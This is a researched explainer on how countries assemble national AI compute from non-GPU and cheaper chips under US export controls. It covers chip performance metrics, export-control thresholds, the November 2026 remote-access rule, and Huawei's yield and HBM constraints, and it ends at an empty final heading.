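# Building national AI compute from non-GPU and lower-cost hardware under export controls and chip scarcity

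## Why countries look beyond Nvidia's GPUs

National AI compute is the computing capacity that a country's companies, researchers and public bodies can use to build and run artificial intelligence. It usually relies on graphics processing units (GPUs), and one American company, Nvidia, sells most of the GPUs used for AI. Many countries cannot get as many of Nvidia's best chips as they want. Some have turned to other hardware: Ascend processors from the Chinese company Huawei, Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium, Intel's Gaudi, GPUs from Nvidia's rival AMD, the ordinary processors in existing servers, and chips of their own design.

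A few companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the world's total in May 2026 was equivalent to around 20 million Nvidia H100s, a GPU that first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI also calculated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the total at the end of 2025, though its data miss some owners. India's national programme, the IndiaAI Mission, had secured roughly 38,000 GPUs by February 2026, according to Business Today (2026). Even if all of them were H100s, they would make up only about 0.2% of the world's total.

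### What a country has to assemble

*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a study for the Washington think tank CNAS, defines compute as specialised chips and the data centres and infrastructure that AI systems need. In practice, that means chips, memory, a network, software and electric power, and a shortage of any one leaves the others partly idle.

A GPU is a processor that does thousands of simple calculations at once and that programmers can use for many kinds of work. Nvidia's B300, a recent model, has a peak of 13.5 petaflops (13,500 trillion operations a second) on 4-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's comparison of Nvidia and Huawei. An accelerator is any chip built to speed up AI arithmetic, GPUs included. A non-GPU accelerator gives up some of the GPU's flexibility to specialise in multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices), which makes up most of the work in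 a modern AI model. Google's TPU is the best-known example, and its seventh generation performs about 2.3 times as many operations a second as Nvidia's H100. A CPU, or central processing unit, is the ordinary processor found in every computer. It handles varied, branching tasks well but is slow at bulk arithmetic and at reading memory. A server CPU with twelve channels of standard DDR5-4800 memory reads at most about 0.46 terabytes a second, compared with 8 for a B300.

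Those last two figures are memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second. High bandwidth depends on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies placed beside the processor in the same package and joined to it by thousands of very short connections. The larger version of Huawei's Ascend 950DT has 144 gigabytes of memory. HBM is scarce, and the shortage is currently the main limit on Huawei's output.

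Large models need many chips, so the network between them matters almost as much as the chips. Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 GPUs. Each can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others in the rack, but only 100 to chips outside it. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks, and each can send 400 gigabytes a second to the others.

A layer of software turns the model's mathematics into instructions for a particular processor. Nvidia's is CUDA. Huawei's is CANN, which was first released in 2018 and which Epoch AI judges to be years behind CUDA. The quality of this software strongly affects utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that a real job uses. A chip with a peak of 1 petaflop that sustains 0.4 petaflops of useful work has a utilisation of 40%. Epoch AI notes that the choice of inference software can change performance more than tenfold on identical hardware.

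Power is the remaining constraint. Sunil Gupta, head of the Indian data-centre company Yotta, told Business Today that AI for India's whole population would require 6 to 9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Yotta sells such capacity, so his estimate is probably a little high.

Chips differ so much that simply counting them is misleading. The usual alternative is to convert them to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) does this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. By this measure, one million seventh-generation TPUs equal 2.3 million H100s, while the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 equal only 880,000. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counted chips instead, and projected 14.3 million accelerators in the United States and about 4.6 million in China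 at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled ones. CSIS acknowledges that this three-to-one ratio understates the gap, since the American chips are faster. But H100-equivalents leave out memory, network and software, so two countries with the same total may get very different amounts of work done.

### Training, prefill and decode

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, step by step using enormous quantities of data. It uses many closely connected chips at once. CSIS estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 25,000 GPUs to train. Inference runs the finished model once for every request. A single copy may need only a few chips, but demand grows with the number of users. Egan therefore argues that better algorithms do not remove the need for hardware. The compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months,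 but the supply of chips still limits how widely a country can deploy the model.

Inference has two stages, which strain different parts of the chip. In prefill the model reads the prompt, and in decode it writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For example, a model with 30 billion one-byte parameters might run on a single Ascend 950DT, which can do 1 petaflop on 8-bit numbers and read 4 terabytes a second. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, or about 60 billion operations in total.

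- **Prefill.** A prompt of 10,000 tokens takes 600 trillion operations, or 0.6 seconds at peak. The chip can work on the prompt's tokens together, so in the ideal case it reads the 30 gigabytes of parameters once, in 7.5 milliseconds. Arithmetic is the limit.
- **Decode.** Each new token depends on the one before, so the chip has to read all 30 gigabytes again every time. The reading takes 7.5 milliseconds and the arithmetic 0.06. With one user the chip writes at most about 133 tokens a second, and its arithmetic units stand idle more than 99% of the time.

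Operators avoid much of that waste by serving many users in one batch, so that reading the parameters once produces a token for each user. Memory bandwidth still usually limits decoding speed.

Huawei has designed its 2026 products around this difference. The Ascend 950PR and 950DT use the same compute die but different memory. The 950PR, meant for prefill, reads 1.6 terabytes a second from a kind of memory that Epoch AI believes is cheaper and more plentiful. Huawei keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT. In the example above, a 950PR would process the prompt just as fast but generate at most 53 tokens a second.

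A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. A model with 600 billion parameters that uses 30 billion for each token needs no more arithmetic per token than the smaller model in the example. But it needs 600 gigabytes of memory, which means at least five 950DTs instead of one. A buyer with many weak chips can spread the experts across them, but this increases network traffic.

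### Three reasons, and which countries have them

Countries look for alternatives to Nvidia's GPUs because they can't legally buy them, because too few are available, or because they are too expensive. Few countries have all three problems.

China is looking beyond Nvidia's GPUs as US export controls restrict its access to them. The United States introduced controls on advanced AI chips in 2022 and has both tightened and loosened them since. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the rules within the US Commerce Department, agreed to consider licences case by case for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed products in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and then stopped shipping them.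 Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Beijing is responsible for part of the barrier, having restricted imports of the H200 to reduce China's dependence on US technology. AsiaOne cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 of the chips were in storage in Hong Kong in November, awaiting shipment to the mainland. Because an H200 has the same peak arithmetic performance as an H100, that stock amounts to about two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. China's government is evidently willing to give up considerable capacity now to build a domestic industry. Chinese buyers also face problems with supply and price, because Huawei lacks the memory to make up the shortfall and the H200 arrangement put a 25% tariff on chips that pass through the United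 States on their way to China.

India's difficulty is mainly supply and price. Business Today reported in February 2026 that the country faced no US restrictions on advanced AI chips. The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that Purushothaman KG of KPMG in India estimated would have limited the country to about 50,000 advanced GPUs, but the Trump administration dropped it.

Even AI builders with funding struggle to secure chips, memory and power, according to Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026). Hsiao's *India's AI buildout accelerates as Vera Rubin demand meets data center expansion* (2026) noted that global demand for Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems was already straining supply when AM Intelligence ordered 9,000 of them for India. Nvidia has also reportedly begun to screen customers in parts of Asia against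 a whitelist. Analysts interviewed for Singal's *New rules of AI chip access* (2026) expected this to cause Indian start-ups delays and paperwork more than refusals.

Gupta put India's imports at 20,000 to 25,000 high-end GPUs a year for about $2 billion, or $80,000 to $100,000 each. That is at least twice the roughly $40,000 that Epoch AI gives for a B300, presumably because the total includes servers and networking.

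Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, published in October 2026, concluded that India is building AI compute faster than it can use it, and that domestic capacity is severely underused despite subsidised rates. This does not refute complaints of a chip shortage, since a start-up may fail to get the chips it wants while other machines stand idle. But it means that a cheaper kind of chip would not, by itself, give India more working AI.

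Some other countries worry that the terms of their licences may change. On 19 November 2026 a new US rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but not India. It exempts qualifying buyers if they or their ultimate parent companies have their headquarters in the United States. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that BIS cited the risk of diversion. The public may comment until 19 January 2027, so the terms could change again. The United Arab Emirates also depends on American consent, though its terms have been better so far. Its May 2025 agreement provides for imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, as Egan recounts. A government planning a data centre over several years has reason to want a second source of chips even while it can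 still buy from the first.

A country's reason for looking beyond Nvidia determines which alternatives are useful to it. India makes up for a shortage of Nvidia GPUs with other American chips. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported that 14 companies had won bids to supply the IndiaAI Mission with hardware from Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon's cloud division AWS and Google. China cannot simply switch to another American maker, because US export controls also cover rival chips.

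### What "non-GPU" does not mean

The term "non-GPU" describes only how a chip computes. A non-GPU chip may still be expensive, made abroad or subject to US export controls.

Google's TPU is a non-GPU accelerator from an American company, so every other country has to import it. It is also not inherently a budget product. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, chiefly because of its TPUs. Being a non-GPU chip doesn't exempt the TPU from US export controls, which are based on performance. AMD's MI325X is a GPU that gives buyers a second supplier besides Nvidia without a change of architecture, and BIS named it alongside Nvidia's H200 in the same licensing policy.

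A chip described as "domestic" can still contain foreign parts. Huawei designs the Ascend in China, but a teardown of the Ascend 910C, its leading chip of 2025, found processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. For Malaysia or Brazil, an Ascend would be a foreign chip, just as a TPU would.

Whether a chip is good value depends on the job. The Ascend 950DT has no authoritative price, but Epoch AI assumes around $20,000, half the price of a B300. At that price, it provides less than a third as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as the B300, but the same memory bandwidth per dollar, 0.2 gigabytes a second. On these figures, the Ascend is poor value for prefill and reasonable value for decode, before accounting for its weaker software.

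Everyday usage often doesn't distinguish GPUs from other AI chips. Business Standard called all the hardware offered by the IndiaAI bidders GPUs, including hardware from AWS and Google, whose own AI chips are not GPUs. An official total of a country's "GPUs" may therefore include many non-GPU accelerators.

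## What US export rules restrict, and why non-GPU chips are covered too

The United States controls exports of AI chips through the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. Each controlled product has a classification number, which determines which destinations require an export licence. Advanced AI chips are classified under 3A090, and computers containing them under 4A090. Chips fall under 3A090 because of their performance, so a TPU that does as much arithmetic as a GPU needs the same licence.

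### How the rules score a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

An H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It does twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. If a chip's TPP differs between number formats, the highest value counts. The B300 can do 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 54,000. TPP uses the theoretical maximum rate for dense matrices. Makers often advertise a rate twice as high, which assumes the chip can skip zeros.

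The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor dies in square millimetres. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19. For chips that makers design or market for data centres, the two measures combine as follows:

- **3A090.a** covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
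- **3A090.b** covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Exporters can often use a quicker procedure for these, notifying BIS instead of applying for a full licence.

The rules include density thresholds because a buyer could otherwise replace one large chip with several small, efficient ones. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, and its much newer L4 both have a TPP of about 2,000. The V100 has an area of 815 square millimetres and therefore a density of 2.5, which puts it outside both categories. Because the L4 has an area of only 294 square millimetres, its density is 6.6, and it falls under 3A090.a with the H100.

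A chip for other uses, such as a gaming card, is controlled only if its TPP reaches 4,800. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090 scores about 5,300, so the company made a slightly slower version for China, the 4090D.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has a separate entry, 3A090.c, which covers any stack that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A standard HBM3 stack is well above that limit, at roughly 7 (819 gigabytes a second from about 110 square millimetres). The entry does not cover memory already packaged with a processor, because the rules classify the whole package as a chip. It therefore mainly affects companies that package their own accelerators, and it limits how many accelerators Huawei can make.

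### TPUs, Trainium and some CPUs

The table applies the formula to a range of chips, using peak rates from their makers and from Epoch AI.

| Chip | Type | Peak rate (trillions a second) | TPP | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | GPU | 148 (16-bit) | 2,400 (just under) | None |
| Intel Xeon 8592+ | CPU | 380 (8-bit) | 3,000 | 3A090.b |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Non-GPU accelerator | 1,000 (8-bit) | 8,000 | 3A090.a |
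| Amazon Trainium2 | Non-GPU accelerator | 667 (16-bit) | 10,700 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | GPU | 989 (16-bit) | 15,800 | 3A090.a |
| AMD MI325X | GPU | 1,307 (16-bit) | 20,900 | 3A090.a |
| Google TPU, seventh generation | Non-GPU accelerator | 4,614 (8-bit) | 36,900 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia B300 | GPU | 13,500 (4-bit) | 54,000 | 3A090.a |

BIS meant to include non-GPU accelerators. Its list of targeted chips included tensor processing units and application-specific chips alongside GPUs, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET). The list left out CPUs, but the wording of the rule covers any digital processor with high enough performance.

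CSET analysed more than 900 AI chip products, using data from about 2024, to identify CPUs that exceeded the export-control thresholds. It found that three of Tachyum's Prodigy processors and Tesla's D1 might need a full licence for export to China, and that 13 of Intel's Xeon server processors might need a quicker type of licence. CPUs can reach these thresholds because designers have added units that multiply matrices, such as the Advanced Matrix Extensions in recent Xeons.

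CPU makers rarely publish a figure for operations per second, so CSET multiplied the operations each core does per clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. The result depends on which clock speed is used. Each of the 64 cores in the Xeon 8592+ can do 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle. At 2.9 gigahertz, the boost speed for all cores, the chip has a TPP of about 3,000 and a density of 2, which puts it in 3A090.b. At its base speed of 1.9 gigahertz, its TPP is about 2,000 and it falls in neither category. CSET used the boost speed where it could, and asked BIS to set a standard.

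CSET expected more CPUs to cross the 4,800 TPP threshold as they improved, and they have. By CSET's method, Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P, released in 2024, has a TPP of about 6,700.

Whether BIS should control CPUs is less clear. If it exempted them, China could use more of them for inference and keep its scarce accelerators for developing new models. But CSET expects American makers would easily get around a control by disabling the matrix units in the CPUs they sell to China. It also warns that Chinese buyers who fear losing access may switch early to domestic CPUs. Such a switch would be costly for Intel, which earned 27% of its revenue in China in 2023.

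### How the rules developed

BIS introduced the controls on 7 October 2022. The first version covered chips that had a score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same arithmetic performance as its A100 but a slower connection to other chips, and sold it legally in China.

A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap by dropping the connection test and adding one for performance density. BIS also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, including the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. The requirement also covered companies based in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo (Group D:5), wherever they operate. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that this still applied to those companies' foreign subsidiaries,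 according to the legal commentary *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026).

Until December 2024, BIS restricted finished chips and the machines that make them. That month, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the controls to HBM, the component that Chinese chip designers found hardest to replace.

The Biden administration's broadest measure was the AI Diffusion Rule, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for close allies, and for the first time controlled the parameters of some advanced closed AI models. Most countries would have had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. That is about 50,000 H100s, the limit KPMG's analyst gave for India. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes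 a separate allowance for small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year. That is about 1,700 H100s.

The Diffusion Rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months.

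BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review in January 2026 for license applications to sell certain chips to China. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse these applications. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X falls just under both limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second, while the B300 far exceeds them.

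The exporter has to show that sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment, and the buyer has to screen its remote users. The policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States, where they incur the 25% tariff, before going to China.

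This policy still appears to be in force. The summary of the November 2026 rule does not list it among the provisions that BIS changed, and Nvidia was selling licensed chips to China as late as October. But case-by-case review does not guarantee approval, and BIS can become stricter without publishing a new rule.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed who can rent chips, buy them or have them made. The text uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an executive order, but the hardware is the same. According to BIS's press release (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text, although BIS normally drafts its own rules.

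Until then, a Chinese company could legally rent chips it could not buy. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule largely keeps that principle and controls the hardware instead. A supplier needs a licence to send controlled chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in Group D:5 or Macau, or to their subsidiaries.

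Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s, 325 seventh-generation TPUs or 220 B300s. The B300s would fill roughly three of Nvidia's standard racks. That much compute is enough to serve a model to many users or to train a modest one. It is well short of the cluster that trained GPT-4, whose 25,000 GPUs had a combined TPP of about 125 million if they were A100s, as press reports said.

Morrison Foerster sets out several provisions that make this control hard to avoid:

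- The limit applies to linked data centres as one, if they share resources and balance work between them.
- An owner who bought chips for another purpose needs a licence before switching them to Chinese customers above the limit.
- A foreign-made server that contains a controlled American chip is covered, however small the American share of its value.

Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies, because it considers them less of a threat. This exemption may be hard to enforce, since the same chips can both rank videos and train language models. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable.

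The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand applies to buyers in those countries, whoever their customers are. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Amazon can therefore install Trainium chips in its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company would need one for the same chips. For these five governments, renting from an American cloud company is now legally simpler than owning hardware. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system.

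Countries that design their own chips face a different obstacle. Since January 2025, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) has required foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) to presume that any advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a. BIS (2026) summarised the three ways to overcome this presumption in an April notice: the designer could be on an approved list, the designer could meet the criteria for an "authorised" designer, or an approved packaging company could vouch for the chip, for example by confirming that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

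The November rule closes some of these routes to designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips. A start-up in Singapore may now find it harder to get even a modest processor made in Taiwan or South Korea. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in the South Korean trade paper Electronic Times, describes concern that Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies will lose business, because they used the packaging route to handle such orders quickly.

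The rule also formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement and its control on model parameters. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept one important element, the worldwide reach of its rule on advanced chips made abroad.

### How US law reaches chips made abroad

Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. The United States claims authority over the export of these chips through the foreign direct product rule, which covers a chip made abroad if its makers used certain American technology or software, or if the factory's essential equipment is a product of American technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines, and nearly every designer uses American software. Buying a high-performance accelerator from a company outside the United States therefore rarely avoids the rules.

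BIS applied the same reasoning to Huawei in guidance published on 13 May 2025, the day it abandoned the Diffusion Rule. It argued that any Chinese chip meeting the 3A090 thresholds probably depends on American software or equipment, and that somebody probably broke US law by making or supplying it without a licence. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone who knows of such a violation to buy, sell, use or service the product. BIS warned that companies using these chips without its permission risked penalties, and named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples. It made an exception for obtaining a chip only to test its capabilities.

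BIS first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" broke US export controls. The agency soon removed those words, and China's government protested. BIS's legal argument did not change and would also cover the newer Ascend 950DT, whose TPP of 8,000 is well above the threshold.

The United States cannot easily enforce the guidance inside China. It matters more to a data-centre company in Malaysia or the Gulf, which probably also wants Nvidia's chips, American cloud customers and access to dollars, and could lose all of these by installing Ascend chips. For many countries, the main alternative to American accelerators therefore carries a legal risk under US rules.

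### What stays below the thresholds

A data-centre chip with a TPP under 1,600 is outside 3A090 whatever its density. Larger and older chips can fall outside it too if their performance is spread over enough silicon, as the V100's is. Most gaming cards and most server CPUs without powerful matrix units can also fall outside it. The remote-access control covers only items in 3A090 and 4A090, so a cloud company can rent such hardware to Chinese customers without counting it towards the 12 million limit.

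A country can build useful capacity from this hardware, but doing so takes more space and electricity. Matching the peak arithmetic speed of one H100 takes about eight V100s, which together draw some 2,400 watts, compared with 700 for the H100. Coordinating them also adds network traffic. These drawbacks may be acceptable for running small models but are a serious handicap for training large ones.

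TPP measures only arithmetic, so a chip can stay below the thresholds and still be very good at some tasks. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, just inside the limits. It has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic performance, but it reads memory at 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. The H20 can therefore be faster than the H100 in decode, where speed usually depends on memory bandwidth.

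In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 would need an export licence, citing its memory and connection speeds, although the chip met none of the published criteria for requiring one. The government agreed to grant licences a few months later. A country therefore cannot be sure it can keep buying a chip just because the chip falls below the thresholds.

BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies that need a licence even for ordinary American technology, and a separate rule restricts chips for supercomputers in China. Lower-performance chips, including CPUs, come under an older anti-terrorism control that affects a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea. For most other buyers, older GPUs and ordinary CPUs still face the fewest legal obstacles.

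## Why chips are scarce: fabrication, yield and memory

A buyer with every licence it needs may still find no accelerators for sale. Making an accelerator takes months and involves three industries, which make the processors, stack the memory and package the two together. In 2026 memory is in the shortest supply, especially for Huawei but also for buyers who face no export restrictions.

### From wafer to package

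Accelerator chips are made on silicon wafers 300 millimetres across. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light, layer by layer, and finer patterns fit more transistors into the same area. TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines for its most advanced chips. Their only maker, the Dutch company ASML, cannot sell them to China, so SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's processors, uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the 224 million of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs. It expects the gap to stay at about two to one until 2030.

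The factory then cuts the wafer into dies. One lithography exposure covers about 850 square millimetres, which limits the size of a die. Designers make bigger processors by placing several dies side by side. Meanwhile, a memory maker produces HBM by thinning DRAM dies, stacking eight or more of them and running thousands of vertical connections through the stack. A packaging plant then mounts the processor dies and the HBM on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon with dense copper wiring. A mistake at this stage can ruin every good part in the package. Epoch AI assumes that a fifth of Huawei's packages failed in 2024 and 2025.

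JP Morgan estimates that the whole process takes about eight months for an Ascend and about three for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Extra wafers that SMIC starts in December 2026 would therefore not become Ascends until about August 2027.

### Yield, and why Huawei made its dies smaller

Some of the dies on every wafer have defects. The yield is the share that work, and a simple formula estimates it:

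yield = e^(−A × D)

Defects land more or less at random, and a die works only if none lands on it. The yield, or fraction of dies that work, therefore falls exponentially as the die grows. It is about e^(−AD), where A is the area of the die and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. Doubling the area squares the yield, so if 70% of small dies work, only 49% of dies twice the size will.

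Epoch AI gives the example of the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone processor with an area of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of these dies work, there are about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. The table applies the same density to two of Huawei's AI chips, each with two processor dies.

| | Ascend 910C (2025) | Ascend 950 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
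| Area of each die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Dies per wafer, ignoring the edges | 106 | 177 |
| Working dies per wafer | 19 | 62 |
| Chips per wafer | 9 | 31 |

With the smaller dies, Huawei gets more than three times as many chips from each wafer, and about twice as much working silicon. The 70% is an assumption, not a measurement of SMIC's yield, and makers can often rescue a faulty die by switching off the damaged part, so the real numbers are probably different. Smaller dies still give more working silicon per wafer. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason Huawei switched to them. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, whose process is more mature, while the 950 relies much more on SMIC. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also describes small dies with advanced packaging as a way for Chinese designers to reach reasonable yields and large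 volumes.

At these yields, 1.5 million Ascend 950s would take about 48,000 wafers a year, or 4,000 a month. SMIC can make far more than that. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre-class and finer chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports a goal of a fivefold increase to 100,000 within two years, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. Phone processors and other companies' AI chips also need some of this capacity, but even on the lower figure, Huawei would need only a fifth of the total for its Ascend 950s.

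### Why memory is the limit

Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all the processor dies SMIC could supply. They expected Huawei to have enough HBM for about 300,000.

Until 2026 Huawei relied on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies accumulated about 13 million stacks before US controls on HBM took full effect at the end of 2024. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the month between when the controls were announced and when they were enforced. Huawei's 910C uses eight stacks of 16 gigabytes each, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

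Epoch AI estimated how much memory Huawei had left at the start of 2026. It assumed that Huawei got 80% of the stacks, or about 166 million gigabytes. Huawei made 300,000 of its older 910Bs, with 64 gigabytes each, and 610,000 910Cs, with 128 gigabytes each. These chips and the packages that failed used about 122 million gigabytes. The remaining 45 million would be enough for 350,000 more 910Cs, of which 280,000 would work. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up this stock in 2026.

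China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is the main domestic replacement, but it mostly makes ordinary memory. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that it devoted only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. They expect this to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. A blog post, Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026), puts the current shift to HBM much higher, at about 60,000 wafers a month. The lower estimate is more convincing because it fits CXMT's stock-market filings, in which ordinary memory accounts for about 99% of 2025 revenue.

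CXMT also has a commercial reason to shift to HBM slowly. Ordinary memory has become so expensive that it now earns a higher margin than HBM. Wang and colleagues forecast a faster shift in 2027 and 2028, partly because they expect the Chinese government to push for it.

### Epoch AI's model of Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimated how many Ascends Huawei could make from each source of memory, then converted them to H100-equivalents.

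| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents per chip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1,500,000 | 0.59 | 880,000 |

The 950PR figure is Huawei's production target, reported by Tom's Hardware. For the 910C, Epoch AI added 150,000 chips to the 280,000 from the stockpile, because smuggled HBM had replaced some of the stock that Huawei would otherwise have used in 2025. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimates highly speculative.

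To estimate Chinese HBM supply, Epoch AI started from SemiAnalysis's estimates of CXMT's wafer production. It assumed that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all the HBM from XMC, a maker a tenth of CXMT's size. It also assumed that CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers a month only at the end of the year, and that turning a memory wafer into a finished Ascend takes five months. These two timing assumptions cut the 2026 estimate by three quarters. Epoch AI also assumed that the 950DT Huawei ships this year has 96 gigabytes of memory instead of 144.

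Epoch AI usually converts chips to H100 equivalents by comparing 8-bit rates, but it used 16-bit rates for the 910C, which lacks the required 8-bit format. Huawei advertises 300 petaflops for a system of 384 910Cs, or about 780 trillion operations a second per chip, which makes each 910C equivalent to 0.79 of an H100. The 910C therefore counts for more than Huawei's newer chip, partly because Huawei reduced the newer chip's processor area to improve yields.

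Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, averaging 3.9 H100-equivalents each, for a total of about 23 million H100-equivalents. It expects Huawei to make a quarter as many chips, with between a seventh and a sixth of the computing power each on average. Huawei's chips would therefore provide just under 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's, or at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges.

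### Other estimates and Huawei's own claims

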